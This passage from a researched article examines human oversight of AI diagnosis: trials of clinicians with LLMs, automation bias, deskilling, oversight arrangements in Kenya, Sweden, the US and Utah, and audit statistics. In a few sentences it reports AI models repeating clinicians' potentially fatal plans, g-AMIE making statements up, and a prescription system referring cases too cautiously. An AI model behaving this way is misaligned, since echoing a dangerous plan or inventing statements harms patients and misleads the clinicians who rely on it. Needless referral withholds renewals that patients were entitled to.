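| General cases, GPT-4 | Median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Same cases, customised GPT-4 | Average score | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
| Kidney cases, GPT-5 | Right diagnosis in top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In all three trials, clinicians with AI scored between clinicians without it and the AI alone, though in Everett's trial the difference between clinicians with AI and the AI alone was not statistically significant. According to the preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the 75% in the second row comes from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI second, so some of their improvement may come from looking at the case twice.

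Clinicians in the kidney trial lost the AI's advantage when they didn't adopt its correct diagnoses. When a clinician was initially wrong and GPT-5 was right, the clinician ended up with the right diagnosis in only 85 of 178 cases. Wrong suggestions did little damage, changing only one of 69 right answers to a wrong one.

In a randomised study for the NOHARM project, Wu and colleagues also found that physicians often left useful AI recommendations out of their answers. They gave 101 American generalists six cases each and let them use GPT-5.4 for some, any tool they liked for others, and no AI for the rest. Access to AI improved the physicians' scores, which took the severity of mistakes into account, but many AI systems still scored higher alone. Physicians who used the AI exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average. If they had included the useful recommendations they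 left out, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

A dermatology study gives enough detail to fill in the formula. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians from 21 countries answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, first alone and then with CORA. This system searches guidelines and a textbook and cites passages in support of its answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The counts in the paper imply the following breakdown of their 736 final answers:

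| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

CORA was right in 644 of 736 cases, so *a* is 87.5%. The physicians were right in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, so *d* is about 34%. They were wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right, so *f* is about 10%. The ratio of *d* to *f* is 3.2, well below the 7 needed to match CORA's own accuracy. Using CORA raised the physicians' accuracy by nearly 12 points, but copying its answer every time would have raised it by almost 17.

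In 17 cases, a physician gave up a right answer after seeing CORA's wrong one. This is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence gives reason to reject it. The opposite mistake, sometimes called automation neglect, was more common. In 61 cases, a physician who was wrong saw CORA's right answer and did not adopt it. In six others, the physician and CORA agreed on the right answer, but the physician then changed it to a wrong one.

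Citations made the physicians more willing to follow CORA, whether or not it was right. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, the physician switched to CORA's answer 77% of the time if a citation seemed to support it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases without such a citation, but in only 8 of 23 with one.

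A passage can mention the right disease and the right drug without supporting the answer, and the physicians could not reliably tell such passages from ones that did support it. This weakens the case that doctors can catch an LLM's mistakes by opening one of its references. But the numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible than others, which would have made their citations look better too.

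Automation bias was much stronger in a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to about 20% and 46%. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

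At a conference, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a study of 227 radiologists that found automation neglect, the tendency to give an AI's output too little weight. The AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists on a standard measure of accuracy, but because of this neglect, seeing its output did not improve their performance on average. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, which reports his talk, adds that the AI helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's confidence was high. When the AI's confidence was low, its suggestions made the radiologists perform worse.

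The two biases are hard to reduce together. Warning clinicians that the AI makes mistakes should lead them to correct more of its wrong answers, but also to reject more of its right ones, so both *d* and *f* rise. Checking works better only if clinicians learn when to doubt the AI.

Training may help clinicians use an LLM without making them good at checking its diagnoses. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which physicians who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with an LLM, compared with 42.6% without one. But Chanda and colleagues cite another trial by the same research group, in which flawed suggestions from an LLM lowered the accuracy of physicians who had received AI training.

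### Anchoring in both directions

Clinicians and LLMs can both anchor on the first opinion they see, shifting their own towards it. *Who Goes First?* (2022) describes an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists that compared two ways of combining their judgement with an AI's. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists but helped them only marginally, because they relied too much on its advice when it was wrong.

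Everett and colleagues found that having the clinician answer first, an obvious remedy, led the AI to anchor on the clinician. This happened even though they had told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. In the cases they sampled, GPT-4's diagnoses included all three of the physician's 3% of the time when it went first, and 48% of the time when it had already seen the physician's answers. Physicians who saw the AI's answers first also scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, though their total scores were not significantly higher.

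*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in 61 *New England Journal* cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model analysed the case alone, then with a clinician's written reasoning. One version of that reasoning was expert and included the right diagnosis. The other left out the diagnosis and proposed next steps that an inexperienced doctor might take, some of them dangerous.

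The models listed the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average when they were given the expert's reasoning, though much of this gain may be copying, since the expert had already written the answer down. Misleading reasoning made them list it 5.4 points less often. This drop ranged from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to none for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting.

The models also repeated some of the steps that clinicians had judged potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of them, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. A doctor who mentions a mistaken plan when asking for a second opinion may therefore get the same plan back, apparently confirmed by an independent source.

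Lopez and colleagues found two fairly simple ways to reduce the problem. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning, at least in the three models they tested. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average rate of echoing potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. These were simulations with prepared text, so the size of the effect in real consultations is uncertain.

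A system that reads a hospital record is harder to keep independent because the record usually contains the previous doctor's opinion of what was wrong with the patient, as it did in the Boston emergency test. Without those opinions, the AI would assess the case independently, but it would also lose useful information, since previous doctors are often right.

### Dangerous steps and how to correct them

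An AI that reaches the right diagnosis may still have needed a clinician to step in earlier. Chen, Jiang and colleagues replayed 300 cases from a Chinese cardiology department, the American database MIMIC-IV and a set of teaching cases. At each stage, the AI saw only the evidence available so far and had to advise on tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home. People with clinical training rated a sample of these decisions, and senior physicians settled the larger disagreements.

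The AI systems often made unsafe decisions even when they reached the right diagnosis. Among the Chinese hospital cases that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The figure was 76.2% for the American cases and 39.6% for the teaching cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, a proprietary OpenAI model, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases but made a potentially harmful decision in 35.2% of those successes. The most common fault was leaving out an urgent action.

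These percentages measure potential harm, since the AI treated nobody. They also depend on who rates the errors. In a pilot study, ten raters judged the same 50 errors and agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on which could cause moderate or severe harm. The audit did not give human doctors the same test, so it can't show whether doctors would have taken fewer dangerous steps.

In the audit, the researchers also stopped 150 cases at the AI's first serious error and let it continue with different kinds of feedback. Just telling it to reconsider fixed 24.8% of the errors, while explaining the problem, the right action and the reason for it fixed 73.6%. A hospital that gives its doctors only "accept" and "reject" buttons therefore wastes much of what they know.

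However, corrections were often followed by new problems. Within the next two stages, the AI made a new, unrelated and potentially harmful decision in 30.2% of fully corrected cases, compared with 19.7% of cases with a bare rejection. Only 39.6% of fully corrected cases ended with the error fixed, a defensible decision and no new danger. One possible reason is that the AI kept applying the correction after new test results had made it out of date. A clinician who corrects such a system has to keep watching it, which takes much more time than approving a diagnosis once.

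The researchers prepared the corrections in advance, so the audit tested how AI responds to good feedback but not whether a busy clinician would notice the error.

### Deskilling

Clinicians can catch a machine's mistakes only if they can still recognise the disease themselves. Deskilling, the loss of unaided skill after relying on a machine, would therefore lower *d*. In the earlier example, the clinician raised the 80% system's accuracy to 84% by correcting 40% of its mistakes. If deskilling halved that rate to 20%, the clinician would correct 40 mistakes per 1,000 patients but also spoil 40 correct answers, so checking would no longer improve accuracy.

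The best-known evidence is a Polish colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the live video, but still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

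| Examinations without AI | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After the centres introduced AI | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If they did lose skill, they could miss an adenoma that later becomes a cancer they might have prevented.

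But the study was observational, and other things may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Doctors using AI also found adenomas in about 25% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Since such systems usually raise detection, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed, although deskilling could also have lowered the rate with AI.

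Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive because they were used to the software drawing a box around anything suspicious. That might be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year or more, then test all of them without it.

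Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from working out a differential diagnosis, so the Polish result is only indirect evidence about LLMs. Some deskilling may be acceptable if the machine is reliable and always available, much as few people mind that calculators have weakened mental arithmetic. Deskilling is harder to accept when clinicians are needed to catch the machine's mistakes.

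### Whether the pair beats the machine

In 2009, the medical informatics researcher Charles Friedman proposed a "fundamental theorem" of his field: a person working with an information resource is better than the same person without it. The trials mostly support this. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, for example, physicians included the right diagnosis in their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. Defenders of oversight often go further and claim that the pair also does better than the computer alone, which Friedman's theorem does not imply.

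Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, the human and AI together did better than the human alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The pair tended to beat both when the human was better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. The formula predicts this pattern when *d* and *f* stay roughly the same.

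Most of these experiments predate today's LLMs, and many were not about medicine. But two medical reviews reported similar results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies in which clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians with an LLM did not consistently outperform the LLM alone, but considered the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

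The evidence from written cases supports Emanuel's claim fairly well: physicians make the AI's diagnoses worse. It is less clear whether they would do so with real patients. In a written case, the AI has all the information the physician has, but a physician at the bedside may also know a fact that justifies overruling the AI, which should raise *d*. However, a doctor in a crowded clinic may have only seconds to check a diagnosis, whereas Goh's physicians spent about nine minutes on each case.

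Most of the trials also tested something other than oversight. In several of them, physicians made their own diagnosis first and then decided whether to take the AI's advice. Nearly all of the spoiled answers in Chanda's study came from physicians who had started with a wrong answer and kept it. A doctor who only approves or rejects the AI's diagnosis, without making one first, might overrule it less often. That would lower *f*, but it would probably lower *d* too, because the doctor would have no diagnosis of their own to compare with the AI's.

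To test Emanuel's claim directly, researchers would have to assign some real patients to an AI diagnosis that takes effect without review and others to one that a clinician checks first, then measure harm as well as accuracy. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a large randomised trial that measured patient outcomes. The tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term outcomes. However, it supported clinicians and never made a diagnosis without them.

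## Forms of human oversight in use

Health services already supervise AI systems in several ways other than having a clinician approve every AI diagnosis. These differ in who acts first, when a clinician steps in and on which cases.

| Arrangement | Who acts first | When a clinician acts | On which cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every output | AI | Before the patient gets the result | All | AMIE with a supervising physician |
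| AI as a second check | Clinician | Throughout the visit | All | Penda Health's clinics in Kenya |
| Selective deferral | AI | Before the patient gets the result | Mainly those the AI passes on | Mammography in Sweden |
| Autonomous operation with audit | AI | Afterwards | A sample | Screening for diabetic eye disease in the US |
| Staged release | AI | Beforehand at first, later afterwards | All at first, then a sample | Prescription renewals in Utah |

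Most studies measure whether an arrangement saves clinicians' time or makes diagnoses more accurate, but it can do either without making patients healthier. Of the examples in the table, only the Kenyan clinics have had a randomised trial of whether patients recovered.

### Review of every output

Google designed g-AMIE, a version of AMIE, to question patients by text without giving them a diagnosis or advice. A second program checks each reply and rewrites any that contains medical advice. After the conversation, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with its diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

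Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this arrangement with actors in 60 scenarios. Reviewing a case took about 60% of the time physicians needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician could review about 33 cases in the time it takes to hold 20 consultations.

The reviewing physicians approved g-AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. They often added advice to seek more urgent care and sometimes removed statements g-AMIE had made up. But independent physicians judged that the edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in only 4 scenarios and reduced it in 13. The checking formula predicts this kind of result when the AI is usually right and the reviewer makes too many changes.

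Reviewers may also miss what g-AMIE never asked about. It covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the examiners considered important. The two groups of clinicians who worked under the same rules covered fewer (40.0% and 51.7%), though they were not used to taking a history without giving advice. A careful reviewer can notice a missing question and call the patient, but cannot learn the answer from the note.

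The live supervision that Brodeur and colleagues used in the Boston clinic is a much more time-consuming form of review. A physician supervised each patient's conversation with AMIE and talked to the patient afterwards, and another clinician then saw the patient at the appointment. The supervisors stopped no conversations, but they made remarks to patients on three occasions, once to correct AMIE's claim that a patient was still due to have an operation that had already taken place. Live supervision takes more clinician time than an ordinary appointment, so it makes sense for a first trial but not for routine care.

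A rule that clinicians must review every output does not ensure that they read it. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians completed after these appointments, they reported having had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. These patients still had the protection of a full appointment, which they would not have had if the clinician's only job had been to approve AMIE's diagnosis.

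### AI as a second check on the clinician

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Penda's system, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the clinical officer's notes each time the officer finishes a part of them, such as the diagnosis. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one if it has a suggestion, and a red alert if it finds a serious problem. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before going on.

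WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which an AI tool helped a clinician notice a problem she had missed. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert advising her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

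In a first study of 39,849 visits, independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with AI Consult than among those without it, or about one fewer for every 18 visits (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

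*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial, apparently the one that the University of Birmingham described. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because the symptoms had not gone away.

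| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failed | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Died or went into hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI Consult lowered the odds of treatment failure by 23%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial does not show a benefit. WEMU reports the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures, but the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI Consult. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment is weak evidence.

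Treatment rarely fails in primary care, so the trial could not have detected a small improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

The evidence on accuracy is better. Family physicians who read the notes from 2,000 visits found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI Consult. But AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of this improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The groups did not differ significantly in correct antibiotic use or in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition.

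Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. Sofi's *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* reports that in the first study, clinicians initially ignored over 35% of the most serious alerts, and two patients died who might have lived if clinicians had followed the alerts.

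A second check of this kind can catch a mistake that shows in the notes, such as an unnecessary antibiotic. It misses anything the clinician did not write down, although AI Consult gives a red alert when basic measurements such as heart rate are missing. The effect on clinician time is uncertain. Visits took equally long in both groups of the randomised trial, but Sofi reports that in the first study the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. The LLM cost about four cents per patient.

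### Selective deferral

With selective deferral, the AI system decides some cases and passes the rest to a clinician. This works only if the system is more accurate when its confidence is high. Suppose a system diagnoses 900 of 1,000 patients correctly. It has high confidence in 700 of its diagnoses, and 679 of those are correct. A clinician diagnoses the other 300 patients and gets 240 right. Together they are right for 919 patients, and the clinician sees only 30% of the 1,000. But if the system is no more accurate when its confidence is high, it gets only 630 of the 700 right. The total is then 870, fewer than the 900 the system gets right alone.

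The best-tested example is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, which used a cautious version of this arrangement. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, a commercial AI system scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas, but it never cleared a woman by itself.

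AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. With two readers per woman, screening 100 women takes 200 readings. A 44% cut leaves 112, so about 12 women in 100 must have had a second reader.

The radiologists also found 29% more cancers with the AI system. More detection is not automatically good for patients, because some cancers found by screening would never have harmed them. A more useful measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,915 women:

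| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% cut in AusDoc's headline is the best estimate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, but it did not show that the AI system reduced interval cancers. The results also do not show whether fewer women died, which would take many more years to find out.

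The MASAI trial is nevertheless strong evidence that a health service can save radiologists' time without missing more cancers. The main danger is that the system scores a mammogram with cancer as low risk, because only one radiologist then reads it. Having nobody read the lowest-risk mammograms would save more time, but the trial did not test this.

Selective deferral would be harder to use for general diagnosis. The mammography system produces one score for one question, and researchers can compare that score with the cancers that later appear. An LLM that lists diseases for any complaint would need a similarly tested measure of confidence for each kind of complaint.

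### Autonomous operation with audit

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first autonomous system for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. According to the maker's page, Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore*, a trained operator takes two photographs of each eye, and the system gives its diagnosis within 30 seconds, without a specialist reading the images. Two other systems have since received FDA clearance, according to the trade journal Retinal Physician. The maker of one of them, Aeye Health, says clinics across the country can now order its test through Epic, a widely used medical records system (Retinal Physician).

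This arrangement takes almost no specialist time for patients with a negative result. A patient with a positive result, or with images the system cannot read, goes to an eye specialist, who will catch most false alarms. Nobody checks the patients the system clears. The system also checks for only one disease, so a patient with a negative result may still have glaucoma.

An audit can find some of the missed patients. At the sensitivity and specificity from the 2018 trial and a base rate of 10%, the system clears 8,291 of every 10,000 people, of whom 128 (1.5%) have the disease. A specialist who reread the photographs of a random tenth of those cleared would find about 13 of the 128. The clinic could call those patients back, but the other 115 would still believe they were healthy. An audit mainly protects future patients by showing whether the system is as accurate as its makers claim.

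Autonomous screening may get more people to a specialist. Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, studied 3,745 adults with diabetes at Johns Hopkins Medicine and found that more at-risk patients attended eye care when clinics used the screening. This is an association, so other differences between the clinics or patients may explain it. Seeing a specialist is also only a step towards what patients want, which is to keep their sight.

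### How many cases an audit needs

Finding no serious errors in an audit does not mean that there are none. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

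*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Cases reviewed, no serious error found | 95% upper bound | Serious errors per 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

To show that the rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000, reviewers need about 3,000 cases without one. At five minutes each, that takes 250 hours. If they find one serious error, they need about 4,700 cases to support the same claim, and if they find two, about 6,300.

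Penda's experience shows that a clean result from a small audit does not prove a system safe. Its staff reviewed 100 randomly chosen responses from the first version of AI Consult. They could not rate one and found none of the other 99 unsafe, a result compatible with an error rate of up to 3%. In the later trial, the experts judged 4.2% of the red alerts to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The two results do not conflict, because the version, the sample and the reviewers had all changed.

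The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only 40%, they would need to review 7,500 cases without finding a serious error, instead of 3,000.

### Staged release

Under staged release, clinicians check every case at first and then fewer as evidence of safety accumulates. Utah is trying this with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The trial is one of the few public examples of a government setting out in advance how human review should decrease, though it covers renewals rather than diagnosis. The system may not write new prescriptions or renew those for controlled substances.

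Accounts of the stages differ. Healthesystems says that physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. *JAMA Health Forum*'s *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives 250 patients for the first stage. According to Fortune (2026), the first stage covers 250 renewals in each category of medication, and physicians then check 10% of the rest.

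If physicians review 250 patients in total and find no serious error, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors is 1.2% for all drugs together. If only 25 of those patients take antidepressants, the bound for antidepressants alone is about 11%. Reviewing 250 renewals in each category would lower the bound to 1.2% for every category but take much more of the physicians' time.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. When they did not, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians thought the system had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it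 referred.

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, so the second review could only raise the figure. A second review of the approvals might have found some disagreements. The reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

Physicians judged each renewal from the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention kidney disease, both the system and the physician might have missed it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the health record held by the patient's regular clinician.

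Seven months into the pilot, physicians still had to authorise every renewal, so the pilot had not yet tested the later stages or achieved their intended time savings. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. In April, the state's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after it started, called for its immediate suspension. Utah has since expanded its experiment to other companies, and two large health systems have joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

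Some projects first run the AI system silently. In four districts of Uganda, an AI system interpreted cases of fever for four months while village health workers made their own assessments without seeing its answers. iAfrica's *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* reports that the two agreed closely, though the project has published no figures. Because the workers could not see the answers, automation bias cannot explain the agreement. But the workers and the system could still have made the same mistakes, so a silent trial also needs a reference diagnosis. In the next stage, the workers will see the system's answers.

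### When the patients or the model change

A clean audit applies only to the system and patients the auditors sampled, and developers often change their systems during a trial. Brodeur and colleagues expected little loss of quality when they replaced the Gemini 2.5 Pro model behind AMIE with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, after slow replies in the first 50 conversations in the Boston clinic. The 100 conversations without a safety stop therefore include only 50 with each model. The upper bound on the rate of safety stops is about 6% for each model, compared with 3% if all 100 conversations had used the same one.

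Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found it too cautious. This may help patients, but the additional approvals would be renewals that the earlier system had classed as doubtful, so the company cannot rely on the old agreement rate for them. Before release, it could run the new version on stored cases, which would take little effort and reveal any large drop in quality. Physicians would then have to review a new sample of live cases.

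A change in the patient population can do as much damage as a change in the model. If a clinic moves its retinopathy screening from a group with a base rate of 10% to one with a rate of 1%, the system's positive predictive value falls sharply. The clinic would notice this fairly quickly, because the share of patients flagged would fall from 17% to 10% and nearly everyone sent to the specialists would not have retinopathy.

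A loss of sensitivity is much harder to notice. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people a month, 10% of whom have the condition, and a new camera lowers the system's sensitivity from 87.2% to 70%.

| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 171 | 154 |
| Sick patients missed | 13 | 30 |

The number of missed patients more than doubles, but the number flagged falls by only 17. Chance can move that number by about 23 in either direction in an ordinary month, so the clinic would probably see nothing unusual. To detect the problem, somebody has to reread photographs from patients the system cleared, or check which of them later turned out to have the disease.

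Monitoring should therefore cover the system's output, who the clinic's patients are, what equipment it uses, and what clinicians do with the system's advice. A change in patients or equipment is a reason to start a new audit. In Penda's first study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid mistakes, but clinicians could also have learned to write notes that did not trigger an alert. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a review of the patients' care.

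Sampling also delays the discovery of rare errors. If clinicians review 10% of cases, they will have reviewed 3,000 only after the system has handled 30,000. If one patient in 1,000 suffers a serious error, about 30 will have suffered one by then, and clinicians will have reviewed about three of those cases. A clinic can shorten the delay by sampling more heavily where errors are likely or dangerous, and by giving patients and pharmacists an easy way to report problems.

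### When no clinician is available

All these arrangements require a clinician to do the review. Agweyu and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. Clinical officers and nurses do much of the work instead, and in remote areas they often lack experienced clinicians to guide them, as *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* points out.

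For a patient who would otherwise see nobody, the alternative to an unsupervised AI diagnosis is no diagnosis. Suppose 100 people need care and the only physician can see 20 of them a day. At g-AMIE's rate, the physician could instead review 33 AI consultations, which would help 13 more people. A rule that a physician must review every output would protect those 33 people but leave the other 67 without care. For them, an AI system that made more mistakes than a physician might still be better than nothing. In Wu and colleagues' test of medical advice, even the worst system risked severe harm less often than doing nothing did, though the patients in that test already had a doctor.

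But places without clinicians often lack other resources too. In the Ugandan pilot, test supplies sometimes ran out and internet connections failed. A diagnosis does little good if the patient can't get treatment. The boy with the heart defect needed a specialist and medicines, and he may need an operation.

Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in poorer countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. For many of these patients, a clinician was present but gave poor care, so a shortage of physicians is not always the main problem. An AI system that checks the clinician's work, as in Penda's clinics, may suit such patients better than one that works alone.

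## Who answers for a wrong diagnosis

Both sides of the dispute over automated diagnosis agree that somebody must answer for mistakes, but they disagree about whether it has to be a clinician who reviewed the case. "Accountable" has several meanings, and they require different arrangements.

### Four meanings of accountability

Suppose an autonomous system misses a woman's diabetic eye disease, and she later loses part of her sight. She might want to know what caused the mistake, whether anyone was careless, who will compensate her and who will explain what happened.

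| Meaning | Her question | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | What led to the mistake? | A record of the photographs, the software version and each person's actions |
| Blame | Was somebody careless? | A person who should have known better and could have acted differently |
| Liability | Who will pay? | A person or company with money or insurance, whom the law can hold to it |
| Explanation | Who will tell me what happened? | Someone who can read the record and has a duty to talk to her |

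She can get all four answers even if no clinician looked at her photographs before she got the result. An investigator can find the cause from the record, and a company can pay. The clinic may be to blame for using a dirty camera, or the manufacturer for ignoring a failed test. If everyone did their work well and the system missed her disease because no test finds every case, nobody is to blame, but she may still deserve money and an explanation.

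The duty to explain is the best reason to involve a clinician in each case. A doctor who examined a patient's eyes can tell her what they looked like that day, which a manager reading a log cannot. But a clinician who spent ten seconds approving the result would have little to add to the log.

Parsons and Rodman want clinicians to own the risk of each decision, and their main concern is blame. A doctor can fairly accept blame only for what they could have changed. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* therefore proposes holding each party accountable for what it controls, so that clinicians do not answer for the design of a model they did not build or audit.

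### A suspicious thyroid nodule

In *Clinician in the loop* (2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a case in which any choice carries some risk. An endocrinologist, or hormone specialist, scans a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and finds a lump that looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. The endocrinologist can accept the warning and take a biopsy, or overrule it and explain why.

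| | The nodule is a cyst | The nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the warning | The patient has an unnecessary biopsy | The patient gets treatment in time |
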